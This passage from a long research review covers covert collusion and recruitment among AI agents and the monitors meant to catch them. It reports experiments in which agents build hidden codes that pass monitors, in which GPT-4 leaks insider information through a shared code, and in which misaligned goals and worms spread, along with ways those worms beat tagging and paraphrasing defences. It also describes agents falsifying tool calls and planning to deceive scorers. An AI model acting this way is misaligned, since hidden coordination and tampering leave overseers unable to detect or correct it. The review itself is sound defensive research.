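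Motwani and colleagues asked copies of GPT-4, which could not communicate with each other, to choose a way of hiding messages. The copies agreed on a simple scheme about 56% of the time and on a complex one about 16% of the time. When told to pass a message while an overseer monitored them, agents succeeded without detection about 26% of the time. The researchers concluded that models were not capable of advanced steganography and that ordinary monitoring would probably contain the risk. But they also found that more capable models agreed more often, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

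Later models need less help to hide messages. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski and colleagues prompted models to hide messages with and without a code. According to *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the models could hide information in ordinary text even when nobody supplied a code. *Despite Instructions* also cites a 2026 study by Rippin and colleagues in which separately prompted models chose similar schemes. The researchers asked for steganography in all these experiments, so the experiments measure what models can do on request.

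*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between copies of a model and other models. The researchers told three smaller models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to hide short messages in answers to everyday questions. Each model got a rule for turning the message into a code, but most of the rules didn't specify how the code should appear in the text. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash often found its own way of putting the code into the text. Under one rule, Gemini recovered the hidden message from 331 of its 400 texts, although a program that searched for the code in its literal form found it in none of them.

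Tailor and colleagues then gave all three models the same rule and the same 158 texts, of which Gemini had written 153. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. We would expect this result if copies of a model shared a private way of writing.

This result is also what we would expect if Gemini were simply better at decoding. When the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols from 72 of Gemini's texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 5 successes to 57, and GPT-5.4 mini from 16 to 30. So a different model could often read the code once it was told how. Only five of the 158 texts came from GPT-5.4 mini and none came from Claude Haiku 4.5, so the comparison can't show whether those models would have had the same advantage with texts by their own copies.

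Gemini also seems to have guessed a little, though it mostly read the hidden message. When the researchers changed one letter of the message in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original 44 times and the altered version only 4 times, perhaps because it was correcting what looked like a spelling mistake. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

### How training can produce hidden signals

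Agents may also learn to hide messages without being asked. Motwani and colleagues explain why with a simple model of training, in which an agent's score is the sum of one part for reaching its goal and another for keeping to the rules. Suppose honest work earns 10 and collusion earns 14, with a penalty of 6 if someone detects it. Open collusion then earns 8, while secret collusion earns the full 14. Training that rewards the highest score will therefore favour secrecy, even if the agents have no wish to deceive.

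In this example, honest work would earn a higher reward than open collusion, so the penalty deters agents that can't hide their collusion but gives those that can a reason to hide it. Anderson makes a similar point about adding another language model to grade agents for bad behaviour. As long as the behaviour still earns a high reward, agents are under pressure to do it more subtly or to collude against the grader.

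*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of agents learning to hide their messages, which they did only after an outside process had changed them over many rounds. In one version, the researchers trained the agents' weights. In another, they left the weights alone, and separate models studied labelled examples and rewrote the agents' instructions. Ghanem summarises the result as steganographic collusion that emerged from badly specified rewards and could survive paraphrasing, in which a program rewords every message before delivery. Dineen and colleagues add that the hidden signals survive when the training has optimised them against paraphrasing.

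Motwani and colleagues also describe a case that involved no training. They gave GPT-4 inside information about companies and told it not to share any. GPT-4 refused a user's requests for investment tips until the user supplied shared knowledge that the overseer supposedly lacked and that they could use as a code. It then passed on the information in disguised form. This was a single staged demonstration with an old model and a human partner who wanted the tip.

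### Hidden signals that nobody asked for

Dineen and colleagues tested whether two agents could develop a code just by working together. In their main experiment, a sender employed by a security company knew which of four network connections was malicious, and a receiver employed by a customer had to choose one to block. In each round, the sender wrote a summary of the same public report, which contained no clue to the answer. Its instructions were to keep its finding confidential and to include only what the report supported.

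A monitor compared each summary with the report, without seeing earlier messages, and blocked anything that looked like a disclosure or a code. After each round, both agents learned whether the receiver had blocked the right connection, and the sender also saw which connection the receiver had chosen. Nobody gave the agents a code or trained them during the game. But the team scored only when the receiver got the answer right, so the agents had a reason to break the rule.

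When two agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol began playing, the receiver guessed the sender's hidden meaning at chance, which is 25%. After 60 rounds it was right 98.8% of the time, averaged over ten games, and the monitor approved every message in the final checks. The agents probably learned this by trial and error. The sender's wording varies slightly with what it knows, the receiver guesses, and when the guess is right, both agents can repeat what worked. By the end, two summaries with different hidden meanings might differ only in how they phrased one unimportant fact.

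The researchers confirmed that the wording carried the information. When they swapped in a summary that the sender had written for a different connection, the receiver chose that other connection in all 160 tests. A receiver with no memory of the game was right only 26.2% of the time when given the original summaries.

Other senders did less well with the same receiver:

| Sender | Receiver correct after 60 rounds | Final messages that passed the monitor |
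|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 scored below chance because rejected messages counted as errors. Claude Opus 5 established a channel in three of its ten games. Dineen and colleagues suggest that some models may have crossed a capability threshold, but five senders is a small sample, and a low score could also mean that a model was following its instructions.

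This result shows that the agents needed a shared history to signal to each other, and that being copies of the same model helped only a little. The monitor and the receiver without a memory both ran on Sol, like the sender, yet the monitor let the messages through and the receiver could do little with them. The agents didn't need identical weights, since Terra did almost as well as Sol at sending to a Sol receiver.

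Copies share some expectations from the start. In a separate test, the researchers asked Sol agents to match four secret values with four descriptions of the weather. Senders and receivers favoured the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms, so a new receiver could read every value on first contact. But a monitor could probably also guess an order obvious enough to need no prior agreement. When the sender used a conflicting order, a new receiver got every value wrong at first but had recovered by the eighth round.

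The agents in the security game developed a code even though they began as strangers, but they had advantages that a recruiter would lack at first contact. They met 60 times, learned at once whether each message had worked, and had only four possible messages to tell apart. Most importantly, the receiver was already trying to find out what the sender knew. A peer that isn't looking for a hidden meaning would have no reason to make the guesses from which a code develops. A recruiter that has worked with the same colleague for weeks, on tasks where both see the results, is in a much better position than one that has just arrived.

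It is also unclear how far the senders meant to disobey. In a simpler game, the sender chose among four ready-made summaries. Even when the researchers kept erasing the sender's memory, the receiver did better than chance, because the sender kept choosing the same summary for one of the values. A receiver that pays close enough attention can learn a secret from the sender's habits without either agent recruiting the other.

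Paraphrasing the messages reduced covert signaling but did not prevent it. When another Sol agent paraphrased the final summaries in the ten games, the receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. In three new games with paraphrasing from the first round, the agents learned more slowly but still reached between 75% and 87.5% accuracy. Some paraphrases also changed the facts, for instance by describing available logs as being under review.

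The monitor in these games judged each message on its own, which made signals harder to detect than they would have been with a record of the whole game. In the simpler game, the researchers used the final rounds to work out which sentence stood for which value. They could then decode the fourth-round messages more accurately than the receiver had at the time, so those messages already carried information that the receiver had not yet learned to use.

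### Influence that neither agent notices

A message can also affect an agent without telling it anything, through associations that make no sense to a human reader. For example, a prompt that makes a language model favour the number 613 also makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. Researchers call this subliminal prompting and don't fully understand why it happens.

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a bias could pass from agent to agent. They tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a small model and picked those with the strongest effect on its choice of animal. They then set up a chain of six agents and told the first to love a chosen number and spread its enthusiasm. The other five had ordinary instructions. After the conversation, the researchers asked each agent for its favourite animal 200 times. They excluded conversations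 in which any agent had mentioned the target animal, which were under 1% of the total.

All five of the other agents named the lion more often than before. The effect weakened with distance from the first agent but persisted to the end of the chain. Part of it did not depend on which numbers were used, because conversations about random numbers also made lions more popular. Comparing the chosen numbers with random ones is therefore fairer than comparing them with no conversation, and it shows a smaller effect. In a second experiment, the researchers report that one agent given numbers chosen to make the model less truthful could lower the accuracy of others on a test of common misconceptions.

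The first agent in the chain was following an order from people who knew what effect the number would have. The later agents were not trying to produce that effect. They passed on a liking for the number and, as far as anyone can tell, did not know that it affected their views on animals. Even an honest agent could therefore spread the bias, and questioning it would reveal nothing because it would not be hiding anything.

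By the three tests, this isn't recruitment, because the agents did not choose their targets or adapt to objections, and the bias did not work through anyone's reasoning. It is more like a worm whose harmful part is invisible. By contrast, the agents in *Mind Viruses* (2026) spread goals by arguing for them openly, and those goals failed to spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas. A subliminal bias comes with no argument for a forewarned agent to recognise, so Anderson expects it to be much harder to filter.

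A recruiter could in principle use subliminal associations to make a target easier to recruit. Because the associations differ from model to model, it would first have to know which model the target ran on and test many candidate numbers on a copy. Agents running on other models might pick up the same liking for the number without the bias that goes with it. No one has shown that a number can give an agent a particular plan, only that it can have effects such as a preference for lions or a few more wrong answers.

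Traits can also pass between models through training, when one model learns from text that another has written, even if the text seems meaningless. Researchers dispute how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, and reports that it often disappears when the model is tested outside the context it was trained in, though it could still occur when the signal was strong enough. The study concerns training rather than conversation, so it doesn't contradict the result with the six agents, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that a bias found in one small model under one set of conditions will appear elsewhere.

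## Why do defences against self-copying prompts miss recruitment?

Most defences against injection worms look for repeated text or for instructions from outside the system, and a recruiter's messages may contain neither. A recruiter has to approach an unfamiliar agent in plain language, so a monitor can read its messages, but they may look like ordinary requests from a colleague. Restricting what agents can access and do is more useful because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

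Researchers have also paid less attention to this side of the problem. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security by the part of the system they concern and by how an attack unfolds over time. Only 6.3% of the entries covered attacks that involve the upper levels of the system, which include coordination between agents, and that either build up over several sessions or begin in the model itself. Chu sorted the papers alone, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is large.

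### An early worm and the defence against it

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested a self-copying prompt on teams in which each agent passed its work to the next. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page containing the prompt, and the others planned, summarised and edited. To steal data, one agent added internal records to the prompt, and a later one wrote code to send them out. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long out of date.

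Lee and Tiwari compared a self-copying prompt with one that didn't copy itself. When each agent received only part of the earlier conversation, the simpler prompt rarely got past the second agent. When all the agents shared the full history, copying mattered less, and in larger teams the simpler prompt was somewhat better at stealing data. An attacker therefore needs copying mainly when it can't reach its target directly, so a recruiter that can message its target has little need for it.

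Lee and Tiwari's defence, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message to show the next agent that the message didn't come from the user. Tagging alone reduced the attack's success by only 5%. They also tested marking, which inserts a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from the user's. Marking stopped every attack until they put underscores between the words of the prompt, and then 76% of attacks succeeded. Tagging and marking together stopped all of them. But Lee and Tiwari wrote every attack by hand, and they warn that automatically generated prompts can get past such defences.

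Later results are just as sensitive to the choice of attacks. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that using several agents to check inputs reduced the success rate of 55 attacks to zero, from 30% on one old model and 20% on another. But *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) cites evidence that attacks adapted to a filter get past it at least 85% of the time. A perfect score against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop a recruiter, which can try other attacks.

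### Matching known or repeated text

The simplest defence compares messages with known attacks or searches for a passage that appears in several places. It relies on the harmful text staying recognisable as it spreads.

Worms often have to keep their text constant. In *Mind Viruses*, agents tended to retell an idea in their own words, and the idea drifted. After several agents had passed it on, one message about American dominance became a message about the computer systems the agents ran on. *Mind Viruses* bred its messages by repeatedly altering the most successful ones, which often produced messages that ordered agents to copy them word for word. In one version of *AgentWorm*, the infected agent even asked its victim to paste the text back so that it could correct any differences.

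Some worms can survive rewording. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, optimised worm text so that its instructions would still work after an agent summarised or paraphrased it. They report an improvement but withhold the detailed results for security reasons. In the *AgentWorm* tests, which stopped at five agents, the version that agents retyped was harder to find by exact matching, but it weakened as it spread. It infected a chain of 3.0 agents on average, compared with 4.8 for a version that spread through a downloadable add-on.

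A recruiter avoids this tradeoff because it needs to preserve only its aim. Tailoring its argument to each target may also make it more persuasive. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one agent tried to push another towards more extreme beliefs, and it was consistently more effective when it built on beliefs that resonated with the target. The targets were playing human characters, which is quite different from an agent receiving a request for database access, but the result suggests that the best wording differs between targets.

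A defender could use a language model to judge what a text means instead of matching its words, but this helps only partly. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that left misaligned goals in their memory for later agents to inherit. An auditor running on Claude Opus reduced the goals' rate of spread from 71% to 34%. A recruiter might be harder to catch, since it can leave its real goal out of the message, as the retailer's report agent did.

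### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection works because language models can't reliably distinguish instructions from material they are only supposed to read. *A2AS* (2025) lists several remedies. A developer can put tags around outside text, or use spotlighting, which marks or encodes the text so the model can recognise it. With structured queries, developers train a model to follow only instructions that arrive in a special format. These remedies all assume the harmful instruction is in text that shouldn't contain instructions, such as a web page.

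A message from a peer is different because it may contain a legitimate request. If the retailer's backup agent treated everything from its peers only as data, it would ignore the report agent's lie, but also every honest request. If it can consider requests, it still has to decide whether the drill is real, even though the separation of data from instructions has worked as intended.

These defences miss recruitment partly because of where developers install them. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* points out that a defence placed between an agent and its tools can't cover the messages agents send each other. Developers can fix that by checking those messages too, but the check could still miss recruitment because both the sender and the kind of request are permitted.

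Labels that show who sent a message have a similar weakness. They help against a worm that pretends to be the user, but the report agent can try to persuade other agents under its own name. An accurate label still stops a recruiter from posing as an orchestrator, provided the software adds the label and the agent can't change it. It would also help an investigator trace a series of requests back to one sender.

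### Tracking untrusted content

Zha and Wang propose a defence that ignores wording. They observe that a worm persists only if an agent writes the attacker's text into a file, an agent later loads that file, and the text then influences a high-risk action, such as running commands, changing stored memory or messaging other agents.

The defence labels outside content as tainted, along with anything an agent writes after reading it. It refuses to load a tainted file into an agent that can still take high-risk actions. When an agent has to read outside content, such as an email, the defence blocks that agent's high-risk actions afterwards. Only a separate procedure can remove the label, so a worm can't use an agent to remove it.

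In tests on one agent framework, this defence blocked every attack that Zha and Wang demonstrated. They also prove that an attacker's text can't complete the sequence if the software checks every relevant read, the labels persist, and an agent that has read tainted content can't take high-risk actions. This is a much stronger guarantee than a filter offers, but it covers only labelled content.

When the recruiter is misaligned rather than compromised, there may be no outside document to label. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* reports that every frontier model tested could pass on misaligned goals through content it wrote itself. This happened in 18% of runs even when the researchers gave the agents only misaligned values, with no explicit goal or order to spread them. Tracking outside text should work better against a compromised recruiter, because the attacker's text came from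 outside.

The method might also stop the retailer's report agent by accident. That agent reads tickets based on customers' emails, so a cautious system would treat it as tainted and block its messages to the backup agent. But the same rule would stop an honest report agent from asking for anything. Zha and Wang say that legitimate work continued in their tests, but they haven't published the detailed rules, so it's unclear how well a busy team could cooperate under them. An operator that found the rules too strict would probably clear labels more freely, which would let some recruiters through.

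### Quarantine

Quarantine assumes that the operator can find the affected agents, and that isolating or resetting them ends the problem. This can be difficult even for worms. *AgentWorm* reports 90 trials in which infected agents were restarted five times, and no agent ever removed the worm on its own. The paper also projects the worm's spread among 40,000 agents that each meet five peers per round. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents every round, between 37% and 58% would still be infected in the long run, depending on the model. The projection is simplified, but it shows how reinfection can undo a cleanup.

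After recruitment, there may be no foreign text to find. Even if the operator identifies and removes the recruiter, its recruits could carry on. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested this with opinions by adding agents that stubbornly held a misaligned opinion to a population of 50 and later removing them. If there had been enough stubborn agents, the others kept the opinion because they continued to influence one another.

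Resetting the recruits' memory might not be enough either. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, goals lasted through 100 unrelated sessions. When the researchers removed the agents' memory, the goals still spread in 11% of cases because agents passed them on through ordinary files. An operator would therefore have to check what a recruited agent had written as well as the agent itself. If the agent was recruited for a single theft, it may finish the theft before the operator can quarantine it.

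### What a filter does to the rate of spread

A filter that blocks enough attempts to stop a worm may still fail against a recruiter. Suppose an infected agent reaches five peers and each complies with probability 0.3. It converts 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 agents on average, each of those converts another 1.5, and the worm spreads. A filter that blocks 60% of attempts reduces the probability to 0.12 and the average to 0.6, so the worm dies out.

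Now suppose a recruiter also succeeds with probability 0.12 on each attempt, with the filter in place, but makes three attempts on each peer. The probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.12)³ ≈ 0.32

With five peers, the recruiter converts about 1.6 agents, slightly more than the worm did without a filter.

| Case | Success per attempt | Attempts per peer | Average converted |
|---|---|---|---|
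| Worm, no filter | 0.30 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Worm, with filter | 0.12 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Recruiter, with filter | 0.12 | 3 | 1.6 |

These numbers are invented, and the result holds only if the attempts are independent, every recruit becomes an equally persistent recruiter with five new peers of its own, and nobody reports an attempt or warns the others.

Independence is the most doubtful of these. A worm that sends the same text three times gains little, because a filter that recognises the text once will probably do so again. A recruiter can reword its request, but a target with a good reason to refuse may refuse every version. In *AgentWorm*, allowing up to three attempts raised the worm's success rate against agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to about 90%. Against GLM-5, the rate rose only from 48% to 56%.

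Persistence also gives the recruiter more chances to be caught. If each failed attempt had a one in ten chance of leading to a report, and the recruiter in the example carried on through all five peers, it would have about a 70% chance of being reported at least once.

The rate of spread may also be the wrong measure. If the retailer's report agent approaches only the backup agent, three times, with the same chance of success on each attempt, it converts 0.32 agents on average. By the standard for worms, that is well under control, yet the report agent has almost a one in three chance of getting the entire customer database. A defender worried about such a theft should estimate how likely the recruiter is to convert at least one agent with the access it needs.

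### How easily ideas spread by persuasion at present

*Mind Viruses* is the most direct test of whether agents can spread misaligned ideas by open persuasion, and its results are fairly reassuring. The researchers put six agents on a shared coding project and told one to spread an idea by messaging the others. At the end, a language model judged from each agent's memory file whether the agent was now advocating the idea.

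Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones such as whale conservation. The belief that AI should dominate humans took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. In many runs with harmful ideas, converted agents discussed how to convert or "purge" their teammates.

In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. If an agent passes the idea on with probability p at each meeting, it has to meet more than 1/p others for the idea to keep spreading. The researchers bred messages that spread through long chains and led agents to delete files or run unknown software. But warning the target about self-spreading ideas stopped these messages, even when the researchers tried to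 breed ones that would overcome the warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the message from its own files.

The researchers concluded that the threat is real but currently limited. A harmful message takes a lot of work to develop and may fail on a different model. Developers' work against jailbreaks also helps stop it. In today's coding teams, an attacker that compromises one agent often gets access to the whole machine anyway, so it doesn't need to spread. This last reason would be weaker in a company that gave each agent separate permissions.

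Anderson takes the study as evidence that such spread is easy to mitigate for now, but adds that the result might partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic ideas. The ideas that matter are those that would arise and spread in real groups of agents, which researchers can't easily sample. A language model instructed to make an idea spread wrote the messages in *Mind Viruses*, and many were full of talk about consciousness, resonance and science-fiction networks. By contrast, the arguments that worked in July 2026 were about the agents' own task, for example that a "poisoned" agent had nothing left to lose.

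This objection is especially strong for recruitment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on even harmless messages because it regarded self-copying as harmful, but a recruiter needn't ask anyone to copy anything. A warning about self-spreading ideas would therefore probably do little to make the backup agent suspicious of a colleague asking about a recovery drill. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment was also artificial in other ways. The agents started with very little context, and in the second experiment they could rewrite their own standing instructions, which may have made them easier to infect than many real agents.

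### Defences that work against both threats

Self-copying prompts and recruitment overlap enough to justify some shared defences. A compromised recruiter may begin as the victim of a prompt injection, in which case preventing the injection also prevents the recruitment. Some worms have also begun to behave like recruiters. When a victim hesitated, an agent infected with *AgentWorm* wrote follow-up messages that answered the victim's questions or claimed more authority. The worm adapted its messages in this way, but it still tried to install the same instructions in every peer it met.

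Chu argues that a control in one part of a system cannot detect an attack confined to another part. Even if that is right, a control can limit the damage from recruitment without detecting it. If the retailer's software allows exports only to approved addresses, the customer database stays inside the company even when the backup agent believes the drill is real. The software could also check for a manager's ticket itself instead of leaving that to the agent.

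When Zha and Wang tested narrow permissions against their worm, only the most restrictive setting stopped an agent from both staying infected and infecting others, and it also prevented the agent from doing its job. An agent without permission to send messages stayed infected but couldn't infect others, while one without permission to write files could still pass the worm on. Zha and Wang conclude that permissions can't distinguish a legitimate use of a capability from one that an attacker has induced. They also can't distinguish a legitimate use from one that a recruiter has induced, so a limit on where data can go is more useful here than a general permission to export.

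Blocking the harmful action may work better against recruitment than against a worm. In the *AgentWorm* tests, agents running on Kimi K2.5 sometimes blocked the worm's harmful command but still passed the worm to others. If the recruitment is aimed at only one export, blocking that export defeats it.

Isolation works against both threats because an agent that can't reach its peers can't infect or recruit them. *AgentWorm* reports that running agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, stopped the worm completely. But none of the public configurations it examined had switched on the controls that would break the infection cycle. Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing, as it did before the Hugging Face attack. It also failed in the case of the wiki posts, which *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) says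 the agents made despite restrictions on writing to the internet.

Operators can also limit who may assign work. If software had attached a verifiable approval to every genuine assignment in July 2026, agents could have told that PHASEONE[big]'s requests were not official. Some might have helped anyway because they had the same aim, but an agent that complied only out of deference would have had less reason to. Anderson considers it an important open question how readily agents abandon their own task for one that a group assigns.

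Such rules depend on reliable identities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* calls for standard agent IDs, ways to attribute actions to particular agents, and automatic containment. These measures would help an operator trace both worms and recruiters. They would help less in identifying the first recruitment attempt, because a properly identified agent can still make a dishonest request. Detecting that request requires tests aimed at recruitment.

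## What can a monitor look for?

A monitor can look for recruitment in agents' messages, their written reasoning, the pattern of who contacts whom, what agents do after a contact, and the activity inside their models. Honest teamwork can look similar in all of these, so a single suspicious sign is usually weak evidence, and a monitor does better when it combines signs across many messages and several agents. Researchers have mostly tested detection methods on collusion they set up themselves, not on one agent recruiting another, so their results are only a rough guide to how well these methods detect recruitment.

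A monitor's detection rate is the share of real cases it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Many studies also report AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most real cases if its operator can tolerate only a few false alarms.

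### Message content

A recruiting agent usually asks for something outside the target's assigned task and gives a reason suited to that target. Giving a new reason after a refusal is a stronger sign of recruitment, as when the report agent in the retailer example invented a recovery drill. But an honest agent preparing a real drill would write much the same messages, so the monitor would have to check whether a drill was due.

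Monitors that only read messages can do very badly. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 read every seller's messages in a simulated market and decide whether any sellers were colluding. The model flagged 9 of the 10 markets in which nobody had instructions to collude, but only 6 of the 10 in which two sellers shared a secret code, and it never named the colluding pair. The false alarms came from sellers talking openly about minimum prices, which a human competition authority might also have found suspicious.

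A monitor also can't find what agents never write where it can see. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a worse one. In 1,000 runs, some members had secret instructions to push the worse option, and if there were two or more, they could plan together in a private channel. In 57% of these runs, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. The best detector the researchers could build from the members' public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

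Two language models that judged the transcripts identified colluders with an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it, because the votes revealed who was colluding. If researchers test a monitor on finished episodes, it may therefore seem much better at preventing harm than it is.

Recruitment should be easier to find than this in one respect, because a recruiter usually makes its first approach in plain language. The monitor still has to cover the channel the recruiter uses.

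### Written reasoning

A recruiter's chain of thought may show why it chose a target, and the target's may show it weighing the request. In July 2026, PHASEONE[big] wrote, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." An orchestrator dividing up honest work could write almost the same sentence. A monitor has better reason to raise an alarm when an agent reasons that a request falls outside its task, or that somebody mustn't find out about it.

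OpenAI's monitoring was off during the July test. The company says that chain-of-thought monitoring would have raised an alarm earlier, and the transcripts make this plausible. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and looser criteria gave about 50%. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the automatic scorer and seemed not to expect it to check their reasoning. However, it is easier to say what would have triggered an alarm once the attack is known. To judge how useful the alarm would have been, we would also need to know how often it would have gone off for the tens of thousands of other agents in the test.

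This kind of monitoring may also become less useful. OpenAI has since said that the monitorability of its newest models is declining, which means their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. A monitor that would have caught the July agents might miss agents built on newer models.

Agents' explanations can omit important information even when nobody is trying to hide it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work. A fault prevented the agents from sending enough text for a proper check. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, but the agents mentioned colluding in their explanations in only 2 of them. It is unclear whether the agents in the other 227 rounds colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement.

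A monitor also needs records that the agents can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. The falsifications they noticed were small tests, and the preparations for them were still visible in the transcripts. But the investigators couldn't rule out having missed larger ones.

### Who contacts whom

When agents are supposed to work alone, any contact between them is a warning sign. In July, the agents were supposed to work alone, so a monitor could have raised an alarm without understanding their messages. But it would have had to watch the software package repository they used to communicate, which was not designed for messages.

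When agents are allowed to talk to each other, a monitor has to look at the pattern of contacts. A recruiter might approach several agents that hold the same permission, one after another, or repeatedly contact an agent that has nothing to do with its project. It might also assign work without having the authority. But an orchestrator assigns work as part of its job, and an agent with access to a popular database gets requests from many agents. A record of each agent's official role would help the monitor distinguish these cases from recruitment.

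Contact records also help a monitor judge agents as a group. In *Multi-Agent AI Control* (2026), Makins and colleagues split an attack across several copies of a model. According to Mohsin and Rahman, the attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

For example, suppose one agent copies customer records to temporary storage, another opens a connection to a supplier's server, and a third sends a file over it. Each action has an innocent explanation, but each is three times as likely during a theft as during ordinary work. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the evidence favours theft by at least 20 to 1, no single agent's action triggers it. If the three actions would normally be unrelated, the combined evidence is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, and the monitor raises an alarm.

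The difficulty is in knowing which agents to combine. Among n agents, the number of possible groups with at least two members is

2ⁿ − n − 1

Four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more, ten can form 1,013, and thirty can form more than a billion. With so many groups to check, some innocent ones will look suspicious by chance. A monitor can use contact records to concentrate on agents that have communicated, provided it knows all the channels they use.

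### Behaviour after contact

A recruited agent may agree to something it had refused, use a permission it has never needed before, or leave its own task to work on someone else's. Honest requests can cause the same changes, so these signs are ambiguous. High regret, which means that a team's result falls far short of the best it could have achieved together, is equally ambiguous.

Denamganaï's test, Partner-Outsider Positive Listening (PoPLi), looks for a more specific change. If two agents share a secret code, the partner should react to the exact wording of a message, whereas an outsider should react only to its meaning. The test uses stored records:

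1. Choose a logged moment when one agent's message reached its partner before the partner acted.
2. Have a language model reword the message without changing its meaning.
3. Give the partner's recorded input to a fresh copy of its model several times with the original message and several times with the reworded one, and record what it does.
4. Do the same with an outsider. This is a copy of the same model with the same role and public history, but without the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.
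5. Measure how much the rewording changed each agent's actions, and subtract the outsider's change from the partner's.

The change is the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

where p(a) is the share of replies in which the agent takes action a after the original message, and q(a) is the share after the reworded one. Suppose the partner lowers its price in 80% of replies to the original and 20% of replies to the rewording, and otherwise keeps it the same. The distance is then ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the rewording has no effect on the outsider, PoPLi is also 0.6. Denamganaï corrects for chance by subtracting the distance between two batches of replies to the same message. Otherwise an erratic agent could look like a colluding one.

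Each test market had three sellers and three buyers and ran for ten simulated hours, with ten markets for each condition. In some conditions, the first letter of one seller's message signaled whether another seller should keep or lower its price.

| What the two sellers shared | PoPLi | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| A joint bonus | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| A joint bonus and an openly stated plan | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
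| A joint bonus and a secret code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| A code, when the stated plan agreed with it | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| A code, when the stated plan contradicted it | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

PoPLi clearly separated the markets with a code from those without one. It found nothing when the sellers colluded only through a joint bonus, because that collusion didn't involve a code.

The experiment was an easy case. A script wrote the speaker's messages and the partner received the code in its instructions, so the result doesn't show that PoPLi would detect a code that agents had invented. Every seller ran on the same model, DeepSeek v4-flash, and there was only one kind of task. The colluders didn't know about the test. PoPLi can't detect a signal that depends on what a message means, and it could underestimate a convention that the outsider shares because the outsider runs on the same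 model.

The test is better suited to finding agents that already work together than to detecting recruitment. A persuasive argument in plain language would probably affect the outsider about as much as the target, so PoPLi would be close to zero. An operator could adapt the replay by removing a suspicious message and checking whether the target still takes the same action. This would show whether the message influenced the action, but not whether the request was improper, and Denamganaï did not test the adapted replay as a way to find recruiters.

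Replaying also takes a lot of compute. The experiment used 46 replies, including controls, for each message it examined. That is reasonable for following up an alert but not for checking every message in a large system.

### Agents that belong to different organisations

PoPLi requires the agents' stored inputs, which one company usually can't get for another company's agents. Ghanem proposes a detector for cases where those inputs are unavailable. For example, a purchasing platform that hosts bidding agents from competing suppliers can see some or all of the agents' messages, tool calls and timing, but not their private instructions or the workings of their models.

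1. Over many runs, measure how much an agent's output reveals about an outcome the agents might be coordinating, such as which supplier wins.
2. Shuffle the agents' identities in the records, and check whether the real pattern stands out from the shuffled ones.
3. Compare the agents' wording with ordinary text for the same job, and look for unusual patterns in their timing and tool calls.
4. Combine these five signals into one score.
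5. Score a set of episodes that the operator knows are honest, and set the threshold so that only 1% of them, or 0.1%, would raise an alarm.

The shuffling step works as follows. Suppose two suppliers each bid low in 20 of 40 auctions, but never in the same one. If the timing of their low bids were unrelated, they would both bid low in about 10 auctions, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The standardised difference is

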